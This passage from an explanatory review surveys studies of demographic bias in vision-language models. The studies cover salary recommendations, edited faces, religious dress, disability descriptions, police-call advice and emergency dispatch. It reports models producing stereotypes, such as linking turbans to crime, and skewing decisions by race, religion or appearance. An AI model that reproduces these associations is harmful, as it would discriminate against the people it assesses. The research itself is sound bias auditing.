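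In the multiple-choice task, the model sees one picture and picks either a salary bracket, from under $20,000 to over $100,000, or one of four levels of education. Models put men in higher salary brackets than women, and mostly put White people above the other groups. On education, GPT-5 and Llama favoured women, and Qwen favoured men. DeepSeek often gave the same answer whatever the picture, so its results are not very informative.

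These gaps are less certain than the forced-choice results. The researchers resampled their photographs to test how much the findings depended on the particular photographs chosen. The average gender gap was distinguishable from zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question, compared with 11 of 12 in the forced choice. A second measure, the divergence between groups' answers, was above zero in all eight, but this adds little evidence because the measure can never be negative and chance differences alone push it above zero.

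The salary recommendation is the closest of the three to a real decision. The researchers combined 50 biographies with 80 portraits for each occupation, which gave 24,000 requests for an annual salary in whole dollars. The paper gives the results as percentage gaps rather than dollar amounts. For a race $r$, with $\mu$ as the average recommended salary,

$$\text{Gap\%}(r)=\left(\frac{\mu_r}{\mu_{\text{White}}}-1\right)\times 100\%.$$

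If the average for White candidates were $100,000, a gap of −2% would mean $2,000 a year less.

The racial gaps were largest for CEOs, where some models recommended considerably lower salaries for candidates who were not White. In other occupations the gaps shrank or changed direction. Llama's recommendations varied significantly with race in all six occupations, and Gemini's did in three. GPT-5's did only for doctors (p = 0.039), and one such result among six tests could easily be chance. Across all occupations, GPT-5's recommendations did not vary significantly with race (p = 0.055) or gender (p = 0.349). Pooling occupations can hide effects that point in opposite directions, but the evidence that a face changes GPT-5's recommendations is weak.

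Yet GPT-5 had some of the strongest preferences in the forced choice, probably because a forced choice measures how consistently a model favours one option, not by how much. If a man's face adds only $50 to a model's estimate of income, the model can choose the man every time even though its salary recommendations barely change.

### Changing one feature at a time

Kolli and colleagues tested which visible features matter most. They started with plain studio portraits of 500 artificial faces, without glasses, make-up or hats. They then used an image editor to add one feature at a time, such as acne, a beard, a nose ring or a business suit, which produced about 25,000 images. They reviewed 90% of these by hand, and 98% of those passed. To save computing time, they had the models judge only 15,726 images, covering 34 of the edits.

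Six open models made 25 judgements about each picture, choosing between descriptions such as "honest" and "fraudulent" or "wealthy" and "poor". Each model made every judgement 12 times, once for each combination of four arrangements of the two options and three random seeds. The preference score $\phi_i(x)$ is the share of favourable answers for picture $x$ on judgement $i$.

The study's measure for demographic groups is variation strength (VS). For each judgement, the researchers averaged the preference scores within each group, took the standard deviation across groups, and then averaged over the 25 judgements:

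$$\text{VS}=\frac{1}{25}\sum_{i=1}^{25}\text{std}_g\left(\bar{\phi}_{i,g}\right).$$

With two groups, the standard deviation is half the difference between their rates, so a VS of 0.030 for gender means that the rates of favourable answers for men and women differed by about 6 percentage points on average.

| Model | Gender | Ethnicity | Body type | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.061 | 0.085 |
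| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.030 | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.066 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.049 | 0.040 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.119 | 0.107 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.029 | 0.045 | 0.088 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.015 | 0.026 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
| Average | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.069 | 0.075 |

Age and body type made the most difference, with elderly and obese people getting less favourable descriptions.

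For the edits, the study uses signed bias shift (SBS), the average change in the preference score when an edited picture $x_v$ replaces the original $x_b$ of the same person:

$$\text{SBS}=\text{average of }\left[\phi_i(x_v)-\phi_i(x_b)\right]\text{ over all faces and judgements}.$$

Worn-out clothes had the largest effect, with a median shift of 0.167 towards unfavourable answers. Business or formal clothes produced a median shift of 0.121 towards favourable ones. Acne and messy hair also made answers less favourable, while full beards, red lipstick and thick-rimmed glasses made them more favourable.

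About 15 of the 34 edits accounted for nearly 80% of the total shift. If every edit had mattered equally, it would have taken about 27, so the effects are fairly concentrated. The 80% is a share of the shift these particular edits caused, not of all the bias in a model. The total also includes some harmless description, such as calling a man in evening dress stylish. "Stylish" shifted most (0.244), followed by "wealthy" (0.114), while judgements of honesty, loyalty and trustworthiness barely changed.

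### Does style matter more than race, or stand in for it?

These figures don't establish that clothes affect models' judgements more than ethnicity does, because VS compares different artificial people, SBS compares two pictures of the same person, and a standard deviation can't be ranked against an average shift. The clothing edits also replaced a head-and-shoulders portrait with a full-length one, which may be why even casual clothes raised the score, by 0.047 for both men and women. But the framing can't explain why business clothes helped and worn-out clothes hurt, so clothing does strongly affect the models' judgements.

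Age had the highest average VS of the four traits, and many countries prohibit age discrimination in employment, so the study does not show that protected characteristics matter little.

The results give only limited support for the idea that style acts as a proxy for ethnicity. Business clothes raised the score by 0.098 for Asian faces and 0.127 for Latino faces, with the other groups in between. Across all the edits, the size of the shift did not depend significantly on ethnicity (p = 0.057). The models seem to treat a suit as a sign of money or status whoever wears it. This can still produce a disparity between ethnic groups if people in one group are less often able to afford a suit, and a test that edits only faces would not detect it.

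The 34 edits that the models judged also left out afros, braids and headscarves, which were among the possible edits. These styles would have tested the idea best because they are more closely tied to particular groups than a suit is.

In some cases the effect of style can't be separated from protected characteristics. Long hair lowered the score by 0.021 for men but raised it by 0.006 for women, and multiple piercings lowered it by 0.023 for men but raised it by 0.011 for women. Averaged over everyone, these features would seem to hardly matter. Smart casual clothes raised scores about twice as much for elderly people as for young ones (0.173 compared with 0.082), perhaps because the elderly faces started with lower scores and had more room to rise.

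Editing errors could make the effects of clothing and skin tone even harder to separate. If an image editor lightens people's skin when it puts them in a suit, as the editors tested by Seo and colleagues might, part of the apparent effect of clothing is an effect of skin tone.

### Do forced choices create the bias they measure?

Nobody can tell from a portrait whether a stranger is honest, so the sensible answer is "cannot tell". Both benchmarks forbid that answer in their forced choices, so critics can argue that the researchers create the bias they report. REFLECT is especially open to this criticism because its forced-choice prompt asks the model to approximate how people in society might judge others, even if those judgements reflect stereotypes. A model that complies has shown that it can reproduce the stereotypes, but not that it would use them when making decisions. *BiAxisBias* (2026),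 a text-only study, similarly treats a forced selection as a required answer that the model doesn't necessarily endorse. The image benchmark *DeepBias* (2026) avoids the problem by accepting only answers such as "cannot determine" as correct.

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, tested what happens when models may decline to choose. They used only text, with gender, race or religion stated or implied, and ran their main tests on ten open models. In a typical question, the model chooses whether a school that needs a maths teacher should hire Mary or James. In another version, it can also answer "Prefer not to answer". They measured the difference between each side's share of the choices, so zero means balance.

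When models could decline, the choices they still made were usually about as lopsided as when they had to choose. In a test of who should receive an advantage, a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters had a gender gap of 30.6 points when it had to choose and 31.0 points among the choices it made when it could decline. On the Bias Benchmark for QA, however, the option to decline reduced the gap for nine of the ten models, in one case from 34.2 points to 5.4.

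So the forced choice does not fully explain the preference, but it does exaggerate how often the preference would matter. The DeepSeek model declined to answer 88% of the time in the advantage test. Its 31.0-point gap applied only to the other 12% of responses, so the gap across all responses was about 3.7 points.

The best reply to the critics is that many real tasks don't let a model decline. Software that ranks job applicants has to put someone first. The entrance assistant must do something about each visitor, and its most cautious options, asking for identification or calling security, are the ones that could be discriminatory. Declining can also hide bias. In text-only tests of three models, *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that open-ended questions lowered the measured bias because models sometimes avoided a real answer, even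 when the text supplied one. The paper concludes that no single format gives a complete picture of bias.

Asking a model to compare people side by side may affect its judgements more than forbidding it to answer "cannot tell". When Marcuzzi and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B choose between a man and a woman for an advantage, it favoured women by 77 points. When they asked about each person separately, the gap almost disappeared. REFLECT shows a similar contrast between GPT-5's forced choices and its salary recommendations. A system that ranks applicants against one another is therefore at greater risk of bias than the entrance assistant, which usually deals with one visitor at a time.

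*Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) asks models for stories instead of judgements. It gives them a picture of a person as context, then looks for differences in the stories between groups. Models have less reason to refuse such a request, but a story resembles a decision less than a recommended salary does.

### Evidence from newer models

Controlled tests of faces do not yet cover the models released in the second half of 2026. Google's Gemma models may be improving. In the study by Kolli and colleagues, Gemma-4's VS was 22% to 32% lower than Gemma-3's across all four traits. The shifts caused by edits also shrank, by up to 58% for judgements of personality and by 42% for judgements related to wealth and appearance. But these are small open models, and the trend may not hold for others.

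*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) reports the most recent results for larger models. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL 235B on artificial faces controlled by ten sliders, each of which changes one aspect of appearance. The model compares two faces that differ in one slider and picks the one that looks, for example, more trustworthy. The chosen face becomes the starting point for the next comparison, in which a different slider changes. Over thousands of steps, the most frequent slider positions are those that the model associates with the trait. Each slider runs from 0 to 1, and a median position of 0.5 means no preference.

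Glasses were the strongest cue for "intelligent", "hardworking" and "serious", and smiling was the strongest for "fun" and "trustworthy". This fits Kolli and colleagues' finding that styling has large effects, but traits linked to race and gender also mattered. For "attractive", "trustworthy", "intelligent" and "hardworking", all four models preferred faces with the "East Asian" slider below 0.5. Gemini 3 Flash had the most extreme preferences, with a median of 0.16 on that slider for "attractive" and 0.87 on a slider labelled "Masculine/Receding Hairline" for "criminal".

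The slider with that last label combines masculinity with hair loss, which shows how hard it is to change only one thing. An automatic procedure named the sliders, and the image generator may have linked other features to them. The test also uses forced comparisons, which tend to magnify small preferences. Cherep and colleagues therefore describe these associations as candidates for further study and leave open whether they affect decisions about real people.

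## How do models treat religious dress and visible disability?

Tests that swap one face for another leave out cues such as headscarves, turbans, white canes and wheelchairs. These cues are often easier to recognise than someone's ethnicity, but they reveal less about a person than they may seem to.

A woman can usually choose whether to wear a headscarf, and one who does is more likely to belong to a particular religion. Her headscarf doesn't establish what she believes, since she may wear it because her family expects her to, and a devout woman may leave her hair uncovered. A wheelchair user probably needs a route without steps, but the wheelchair is little evidence of what she can do at a desk. She may even be able to walk, as many wheelchair users can for short distances.

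Most religious identities and many disabilities are invisible, so comparing people with and without a visible cue is different from comparing a group with everyone else. Suppose 40% of the Muslim women who visit the imaginary office building wear a headscarf, and the entrance assistant opens the door to them 10 percentage points less often than to all other women. The gap for Muslim women as a whole is 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. An audit that sorts visitors by self-reported religion would correctly find this 4-point gap, and an audit with edited images would correctly find the 10-point effect of the headscarf.

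### Turbans, headscarves and jobs

Small open models sometimes guess someone's work from their religious dress. Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2026), in *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, showed 420 cropped faces from the FairFace collection to Gemma-3-4B and to two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. The models had to pick, "despite the limited context", from 32 labels that included engineer, farmer, nurse and "Criminal". In some versions of the test, they also had to explain their choice.

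Gemma called a man in a turban a farmer, and LLaVA-1.5-13B called one a homemaker. Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose "Criminal" for a person in a turban and justified this by associating turbans with "certain criminal subcultures or gangs". For someone in a hijab, Gemma suggested social worker, teacher and homemaker. LLaVA-1.5-7B inferred from a woman's green headscarf and nose ring that she might be Indian, and therefore that she might be a homemaker.

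These are individual examples, and the paper gives no rates for turbans or headscarves. "Criminal" was a rare answer. Its highest count across the five models was 8, which fell to 5 when the models had to give reasons. The researchers didn't show the models the same people without their turbans, so the examples don't establish that the turban caused the choice.

The models' explanations often mention turbans, hijabs and bindis, but rarely mention comparable features of people from other groups. However, these explanations don't reliably show what determined the answer. Qwen2.5-VL-3B cited a smile as its reason both for calling a man an engineer and for calling a woman a homemaker, so something else must have led to the different answers.

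Raj and colleagues tested religion more systematically with their generated pairs of people doing the same activity. One of their questions asks which of the two is having difficulty. To find out whether the answer depends on who else is in the picture, they computed

$$\text{PairComp}(i_1,i_2)=S_{i_1\mid i_2}-S_{i_1\mid \neg i_2},$$

where $S_{i_1\mid i_2}$ is how often the models pick a person of identity $i_1$ when the other person has identity $i_2$, and $S_{i_1\mid \neg i_2}$ is how often they pick that person beside anyone else. The models picked Sikh, Muslim and Jain people as the ones struggling more often when the other person was Christian or Jewish. The reverse did not happen. The three models (LLaVA-1.6-7B, Llama-3.2-11B and DeepSeek-VL2) were also poor at saying what Sikhs in the pictures were doing, even though the turban made them easy to tell apart.

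The hiring results are harder to use because the paper describes them inconsistently. It lists Sikhs among the people the models selected more often for roles in one passage, and among those they rarely chose in another. Muslims appear among the less preferred candidates, but also among the groups the models rated favourably across all tasks. Some questions also named the person's group in words, so the picture was not always the only cue.

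### Religion inferred from a face or a place

A model's answer can contain religious stereotypes even when the picture shows no religious dress. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) used 171,000 artificial images of people at work. Within each set, the scene stayed much the same while the person's race, gender or physical characteristics changed. They did not vary religion. They collected more than 57 million responses from five open models of the time, and a smaller number from GPT-4o.

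To find the words that models used disproportionately for one group, they calculated pointwise mutual information. For a word $w$ and a group $g$, this is

$$\text{PMI}(w,g)=\log\frac{P(w,g)}{P(w)\,P(g)},$$

which is zero if the word is as common in text about that group as in text about everyone. GPT-4o then picked out the words that could reinforce a stereotype, and a manual check found that 82% of its picks were right. LLaVA-1.5-7B, asked for keywords, included "terrorist" in its description of a Middle Eastern person. This is a stereotype about Muslims, and the model applied it to someone whose picture differed from the others in ethnicity.

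Most responses were neutral, and the researchers describe the stereotypes as occasional. They needed millions of responses to study rare outputs like this one. When asked to rate people as job candidates or employees, the same models mostly gave similar scores to people of different races. The main exception was body type, with lower ratings for obese people. The models are now old, so the study is best read as history, but it shows that a model can include a stereotype in its descriptions that barely affects its ratings.

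Part of the association may start in the image encoder. *MultiModal Bias* (2023) examined CLIP, which compares images with text but does not generate text. Many VLMs use a CLIP encoder as their first stage. The paper measured, in standard deviations, how much more strongly CLIP linked one group than another to negative words. The gap was 1.72 between Muslims and Christians and 1.69 between Jews and Christians, on a scale that can't go much above 2. For the same comparisons, two other models, ALBEF and ViLT, had gaps of between 0.34 and 0.51. In a test that used only images, with positive and negative images in place of the words, CLIP's gap between Muslims and Christians was still 1.61. A VLM built on such an encoder may or may not use the association when it answers.

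The background can suggest religion as well. Thoughtworks' *Cultural counterfactuals* describes a dataset that places artificial people in real photographs of Christian, Muslim, Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and Shinto settings. The religious part has 30,978 images in 5,163 sets, each showing one person in different settings. The researchers checked that each setting was still recognisable by cutting the person out and having a model name the place, and they discarded the image if the answer was wrong.

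Five open models then recommended salaries and rents for these people. The recommendations changed with the background, but the direction varied by model, and Thoughtworks gives no figures for particular religions. A place is also weaker evidence of religion than dress, since the person outside the mosque may be a tourist. The background hardly matters for the entrance assistant because every visitor stands at the same door. It would matter more for a model that assesses profile pictures or video calls, where a shrine may be visible behind the applicant.

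### The values that models attribute to believers

Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, used the same pictures to ask what models assume about people's moral, ethical and political values. They analysed 4.8 million responses, mainly from six open models. To measure how much the answers changed with the setting, they compared the lists of values that a model gave for the same person in two places. If $A$ and $B$ are the two lists, then

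$$\text{sensitivity}=1-\text{average of }\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

where the fraction is the number of values on both lists divided by the number on either, and the average covers all pairs of settings. Identical lists give 0, and lists with nothing in common give 1.

For ethical values in religious settings, the setting affected Qwen2.5-VL-7B more than LLaVA-1.6, even though LLaVA's higher raw score (0.79 versus 0.60) makes it look more biased. LLaVA's lists also changed when the setting stayed the same, and this noise floor accounted for at least 98% of its apparent sensitivity. The same was true of Molmo-7B. Almost all of Qwen's sensitivity came from the setting.

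The researchers also sorted the values using Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into categories such as care, loyalty and sanctity. Qwen2.5-VL gave people the most care values when they were in a Christian church. It gave the same people relatively more loyalty and sanctity values when they were in a Hindu temple or a Shinto shrine. A newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, listed warmer ethical values for people in a church than for people in a Hindu temple (0.93 versus 0.52 on a measure based on the share of warm words).

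The models' assumptions about what religious groups value mostly don't match what believers report about themselves. Howard, Su and Fraser tested whether the models had learned real differences between the groups by comparing their assumptions with the World Values Survey, which asks people in 66 countries about their own values. They limited the comparison to authority, loyalty and sanctity, the three categories for which they could match survey questions reliably. For each pair of religions, they checked whether the same one scored higher in the model's results and in the survey. The six models matched the survey in 44% to 64% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

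Closer agreement would still not have justified judging an individual. Even if Hindus valued loyalty more on average, the man in the temple might not, and the researchers warn against using such averages to infer one person's values.

Another part of the test showed people in homes that suggested a low, middle or high income, and the most striking failures involved people who looked Middle Eastern. The values that Gemma-3-12B attributed to Black people at different incomes matched the survey's ordering 85% of the time, compared with 19% for Middle Eastern people. Qwen3.6-27B matched it 11% of the time for Middle Eastern people and between 48% and 67% for every other group. Poor image quality doesn't explain this, since the edited pictures of Middle Eastern people were the most faithful of all. The researchers suggest that some models attribute faith, family and deference to Middle Eastern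 people whether the home is rich or poor. If they are right, this is a milder form of the 2024 finding, with models again inferring something like a religion from the face.

The religious results depended partly on the picture itself. When the researchers removed it and named the place in the prompt instead, the correlation between Qwen2.5-VL's answers and the survey fell from 0.41 to 0.04. Text-only results may therefore not apply to images. *MIRAGE* (2026), for instance, tests for anti-Muslim bias with pairs of written prompts that differ only in a name, a word for a group or a description of clothing. A prompt that mentions a hijab gives the model the cue in words, but a model given a photograph has to detect the cloth and interpret it.

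Some newer models decline to attribute values to people. Gemma-4-31B refused more than 90% of these requests, and refusing seems the better answer to them.

### When a guess becomes a record

One of the four tasks in *VisBias* resembles routine office work, in that the model receives a photograph and fills in a personal information form with 20 attributes. The other tasks are multiple-choice questions about one person, yes-or-no comparisons of two people, and open descriptions. *VisBias* tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 Vision and LLaVA-1.6, all of which now have successors.

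The form task tests whether a model's entries are correlated. For example, a model might enter lower incomes whenever it enters a particular race, even though no one asked it to compare races. Clothes or surroundings may explain some of this correlation, and the correlation alone can't show whether the model inferred the income from the race or read both from the picture.

Because a VLM predicts each entry from the image and the entries before it, one guess can influence the next. If $I$ is the image and $a_k$ is the $k$th entry, then

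$$P(a_1,\dots,a_{20}\mid I)=\prod_{k=1}^{20}P(a_k\mid I,a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}).$$

If the religion line comes before the occupation line on the form, a model that has written "Muslim" then predicts the occupation from both the headscarf and that word. The word may add associations the language model learned from text about Muslims. A simple test would be to move the religion line to the end of the form. If the occupations changed, the written guess had influenced them.

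The greater danger comes after the form is complete. Suppose the entrance assistant registers each visitor on a form that has a line for religion, left over from an old template. The model assigns "Muslim" a probability of 60% and enters it. The register records this guess in the same way as the visitor's name, which the assistant copied from her pass. A month later, another program uses the register to decide who needs an escort, without the photograph or any sign that the religion was a guess. The visitor can't correct the entry because she never saw the form.

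Blurring the camera image would no longer help, because the cue is now in writing. Studies that state a person's religion in text are directly relevant to this second program, though they are an uncertain guide to how a model reacts to a photograph. An audit of the program that tested only pictures would miss the problem.

### Wheelchairs, canes and stated disabilities

In the study by Raj and colleagues, the models also tended to pick disabled people as the ones having difficulty. For example, when shown a blind person beside someone with glasses, they were more likely to pick the blind person.

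When the models compared portraits, they often rated wheelchair users favourably for ability and agency. They rated people in portraits generated from the words "blind", "disabled" or "crippled" much less favourably, especially for morality and status. The image generator could explain some of this difference, because it may well draw a "crippled" person as poorer, older or sadder than a "wheelchair user". A better test would edit one photograph so that the same person, in the same clothes, sits in an office chair in one version and a wheelchair in the other.

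*Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, the largest study of how VLMs describe disabled people, supplied the disability in the prompt rather than in the image. It used 200 artificial images of people at work or in everyday activities. For each image, a neutral prompt asked the model to describe the person, and nine other prompts asked for the same description "considering they may have" a disability from one of nine categories, such as hearing, mobility, learning or mental health. Pairing the neutral description with each of the other nine gave 1,800 pairs for each of 15 models.

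The paper's example is a picture of someone working at a desk. The neutral description mentions a tidy office and a calm, professional workspace. When the prompt mentions mental health, the description of the same picture is of a person who seems withdrawn and tense, in dim lighting that may reflect emotional strain.

A separate language model compared the two descriptions in each pair. It checked whether the second one speculated beyond the visible evidence, whether it used deficit framing (pity or language that diminishes the person's abilities), and whether the model being tested had wholly or partly declined to give a description. Its verdicts agreed well with those of annotators with personal experience of disability. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

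| Model | Speculated | Deficit framing | Declined, wholly or partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 0% | 42% |
| Phi-4 | 13% | 1% | 8% |
| Grok-4 | 37% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41% | 4% | 2% |
| Cohere Aya Vision | 75% | 14% | 12% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 94% | 1% | 0.2% |

Deficit framing was fairly rare, even though the models often speculated. Gemma speculated in almost every description but used deficit framing in only about 1% of them. Models speculated most about sensory and cognitive disabilities (73%) and least about genetic and developmental ones (23%), where they more often declined to answer.

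These speculation rates are high partly because the prompt encourages speculation. A model told to consider that someone may have an anxiety disorder can reasonably look for signs of anxiety, as a person might. The rates therefore don't show what a model would write if it only saw a wheelchair or a hearing aid. Deficit framing is more informative, since a model can mention a disability without pity.

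The audit's sentiment scores are only weak evidence that descriptions got worse when the prompt mentioned a disability. The share of pairs in which the score fell by at least 5% ranged from 26% to 86% across the 15 models, and it was below half for ten of them. If sentiment varied at random between two descriptions, nearly half of the pairs would show a fall. GPT-4o had the highest share, perhaps because so many of its answers were refusals, which are not positive in tone. A second score, which measures how respectfully a text portrays someone, fell in 59% to 92% of pairs and is stronger evidence.

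The pictures also varied in race and gender. Models speculated beyond what was visible most for White men and least for Black women. Stereotypes and deficit framing were rare but affected women more, especially Black women.

A more careful prompt reduced Gemma's speculation from 94% to 32% and nearly eliminated deficit framing in every model. So the models can describe the person at the desk without inventing emotional troubles for them, but many don't by default when a prompt mentions a disability.

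### Sexual orientation

There is little evidence on how models treat apparent sexual orientation. A suitable test would show a model a man with his arm around another man, then the same man in the same pose with a woman, and ask for a decision each time, such as whether to accept the couple as tenants. There seem to be no published image studies of this kind, whether the cue is a partner, a flag or a style of dress.

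The existing benchmarks don't test how models make decisions based on sexual orientation inferred from a picture. Raj and colleagues left sexual orientation out because they did not consider it visible, and they excluded mental health for a similar reason. *MultiModal Bias* includes pictures related to sexual orientation, but it measures associations in models that don't make decisions. Datta and colleagues come closer with their character sketches, which changed when a face had been edited to look "gay". However, their edits deliberately excluded partners and flags, and the sketches described fictional characters rather than deciding something like a tenancy application.

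Partners would make a better cue than faces because they are what a landlord or receptionist would see. To keep the model from mistaking the partners for relatives, researchers could state in both versions of the application that the two are a couple, so that only the picture shows whether they are of the same sex.

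## Do these differences reach the actions that models take?

A prejudiced description of a visitor does less harm if the entrance assistant still opens the door. Most of the studies described so far measured models' guesses, ratings and descriptions, and the salary recommendations came closest to a decision. Other researchers have asked models to recommend an action, choose one in an imagined situation, or control a robot. Many of their studies used written descriptions instead of pictures, and those that used pictures mostly tested models that are now old.

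### Should the police be called?

The study closest to the entrance assistant case used real footage from home cameras. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, took 928 videos from Neighbors, a social network where people share recordings from their Ring cameras. The videos came from in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York, and each showed one person. Annotators recorded what the person was doing, whether it was night, and the person's gender and skin tone. About 39% of the videos showed a theft or a break-in. In the rest, the person waited at the door, walked away or talked to a resident.

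The researchers gave up to ten frames from each video to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, all of which now have successors. They asked each model, in separate requests, whether a crime was happening and whether to call the police. They repeated each question three times per video, which produced 2,784 answers per question.

Gemini never answered that a crime was happening, but it recommended calling the police 46% of the time. Claude recommended calling 44% of the time. GPT-4 refused to answer in 81% of cases and recommended a call in 20% of the rest. Even when the video showed no crime, GPT-4 recommended a call 11.9% of the time, Gemini 38.5% and Claude 43.0%. In one such video, a person stood near a door looking through papers. GPT-4 answered that no crime was happening, but when asked about the police, it suggested possible mail theft and recommended a call.

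Jain and colleagues used a regression to estimate each factor's effect on the recommendations while holding the others constant. Darker skin made no significant difference to GPT-4's or Claude's recommendations. Gemini recommended calling the police about 6 percentage points less often for dark-skinned people, partly because it gave more ambiguous answers about them.

The neighbourhood mattered more, although the models did not have the address. According to the regression, GPT-4 would recommend a call 19 percentage points less often in an area where 80% of residents are White than in one where 20% are. The difference was 9 points for Gemini and was not statistically significant for Claude. The models may have responded to the houses and streets behind the person, but the study did not establish which details they used.

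Gemini's raw figures show the opposite pattern. When the video showed a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police 65% of the time in majority-White areas and 52% elsewhere. Both results can be right, because only the regression adjusts for other differences between the areas, such as how many people own their homes. But the conclusion about Gemini depends on which differences the analyst adjusts for.

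The study's main limitation is that it had no counterfactual pairs. Videos from different areas show different people, and six categories of activity cannot capture everything they do. Random variation is a smaller problem, as Gemini's answers disagreed across repeated runs for 9.9% of videos, Claude's for 5.4% and GPT-4's for 0.8%. The result for GPT-4 also rests on only 257 videos because of its refusals, which were more common in areas with fewer White residents.

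Camera owners chose which videos to post, which also weakens the findings about skin tone. Earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues found that posts on Neighbors disproportionately depict people of colour as suspicious. If dark-skinned people in the posted videos are more often behaving innocently, a fair model should recommend fewer calls about them, and equal rates could hide a bias against them.

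The study tested models from early 2024, and no one seems to have repeated the test with newer ones, even though AI now answers some Ring doorbells.

### A bag in the subway and a man at a monument

A more recent test used emergency calls instead of pictures. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, gave 11 models transcripts of invented calls to 911, the American emergency number. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model had to assign every call a priority level from 1 (no police response) to 5 (an immediate response by specialists).

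Each of the 15 scenes came in two versions. Five scenes tested religion by adding Islamic dress or a Muslim name, and five tested race by describing the suspect as a Black man or leaving his race out. The other five changed someone's gender. Every cue was a name or description in text. Each model classified each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, with small changes to the caller's opening and closing words. The total was 19,800 classifications.

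For religion and race, the measure of bias is

$$\Delta=\bar{s}_{\text{with cue}}-\bar{s}_{\text{without cue}},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average priority level. A positive $\Delta$ means that the cue made the call more urgent.

The cues had little effect when the caller reported violence in progress. The average absolute $\Delta$ was 0.015 in those scenes, compared with 0.207 in ambiguous scenes such as loitering. All 34 shifts of at least half a level occurred in ambiguous scenes. The table shows four of these scenes, with $\Delta$ averaged over the 11 models. The two Mandarin figures for race are not statistically significant.

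| Scene | Cue | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man leaves a bag at a subway station | Muslim | +0.385 | +0.227 |
| A man with a backpack lingers near a monument | Muslim | −0.233 | −0.261 |
| A drunk man harasses people outside a bar | Black | +0.116 | +0.062 |
| A man follows the caller home at night | Black | −0.220 | −0.110 |

When the man who left the bag appeared to be Muslim, 9 of the 11 models gave the call a higher priority in English, and 8 did in Mandarin. At the monument, the same cue made little difference to the priority most models gave, but a few lowered it sharply. Claude lowered it by 1.67 levels in English and 2.00 in Mandarin, and DeepSeek lowered it by 1.53 in Mandarin.

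Averaging the subway and monument scenes would hide both effects. In English, the average is (0.385 − 0.233) / 2 = 0.076, less than a tenth of a level, which looks like almost equal treatment. But an innocent Muslim man who forgot his bag could face a more urgent police response than anyone else who forgot one, and at the monument, the police might respond too slowly to a real threat.

Averaging the absolute sizes of the shifts avoids this cancellation but doesn't show their direction. By that measure, Claude was the second most biased of the 11 models. More than half of its score came from the monument scene, where it treated the call about a Muslim man as less urgent, though someone who saw only the ranking might easily assume it treated the call as more urgent.

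It is unclear why the direction changes. Some models may discount the call because a caller who mentions a turban when nothing has happened sounds prejudiced. If so, camera footage might not have the same effect, because no caller has chosen to mention the turban.

The audit is also a limited test of racial discrimination. It compares a Black man with a man of unstated race, so it doesn't show whether "White man" would have shifted the priority too. Each scene is a single story, so the 30 runs measure how stable a model's answer is, not whether a different story about an abandoned bag would have the same effect. The average gender effect, ignoring direction, was larger in Mandarin (0.154) than in English (0.079).

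Even so, the concentration of bias in ambiguous scenes matters at the office entrance. A headscarf or turban is more likely to affect what the assistant does when someone stands outside for ten minutes without ringing than when a visitor shows a valid pass, because the first case is less clear and leaves the assistant more discretion.

### When a picture does not affect the decision

A model may also recognise what is in a picture without using it in a decision. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 570 American adults to evaluate job applicants from written profiles with photographs. Participants who first saw profiles with attractive AI-generated faces then recommended 72.5% of a set of real applicants for an interview, while those who had seen only ordinary photographs recommended 77.4%.

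Alvero and colleagues considered giving leading VLMs the same task, and first ran a small pilot with control pictures that were deliberately out of place in a hiring study. The models could identify the pictures when asked directly, but did not consistently use them in their hiring judgements. The researchers therefore dropped the plan, and they treat the pilot as a check on the set-up rather than evidence about the models.

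The pilot still deserves some weight because it fits other results. Veikherman and colleagues found evidence that models often encode visual details without using them, and Chen and colleagues found that faces barely changed GPT-5's salary recommendations. A photograph may have little effect on a decision that depends mainly on a written CV.

However, a model that sensibly ignores an out-of-place picture might still react to a face. A model might also use photographs in only some of its decisions, in which case the average effect may be small even though a few applicants lose an interview.

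The pilot also suggests that an audit can be misread when the model doesn't use the photographs. Suppose a model recommends Black and White applicants equally often, and still does so when pictures of furniture replace their photographs. This shows that the photographs did not affect this particular task, but not that the model would treat the two groups equally in a task where it needs to look at them.

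### Acting for someone and acting on someone

Some research on agents varies the identity of the person they act for. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with personas, written descriptions of invented people that included their names, backgrounds and preferences. Each group had 20 personas, and the groups differed in race, gender identity or political ideology. For each persona, the model chose between two actions in an everyday situation, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse.

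The researchers measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of choosing an action:

$$\text{DPD}=\max_g r_g-\min_g r_g,$$

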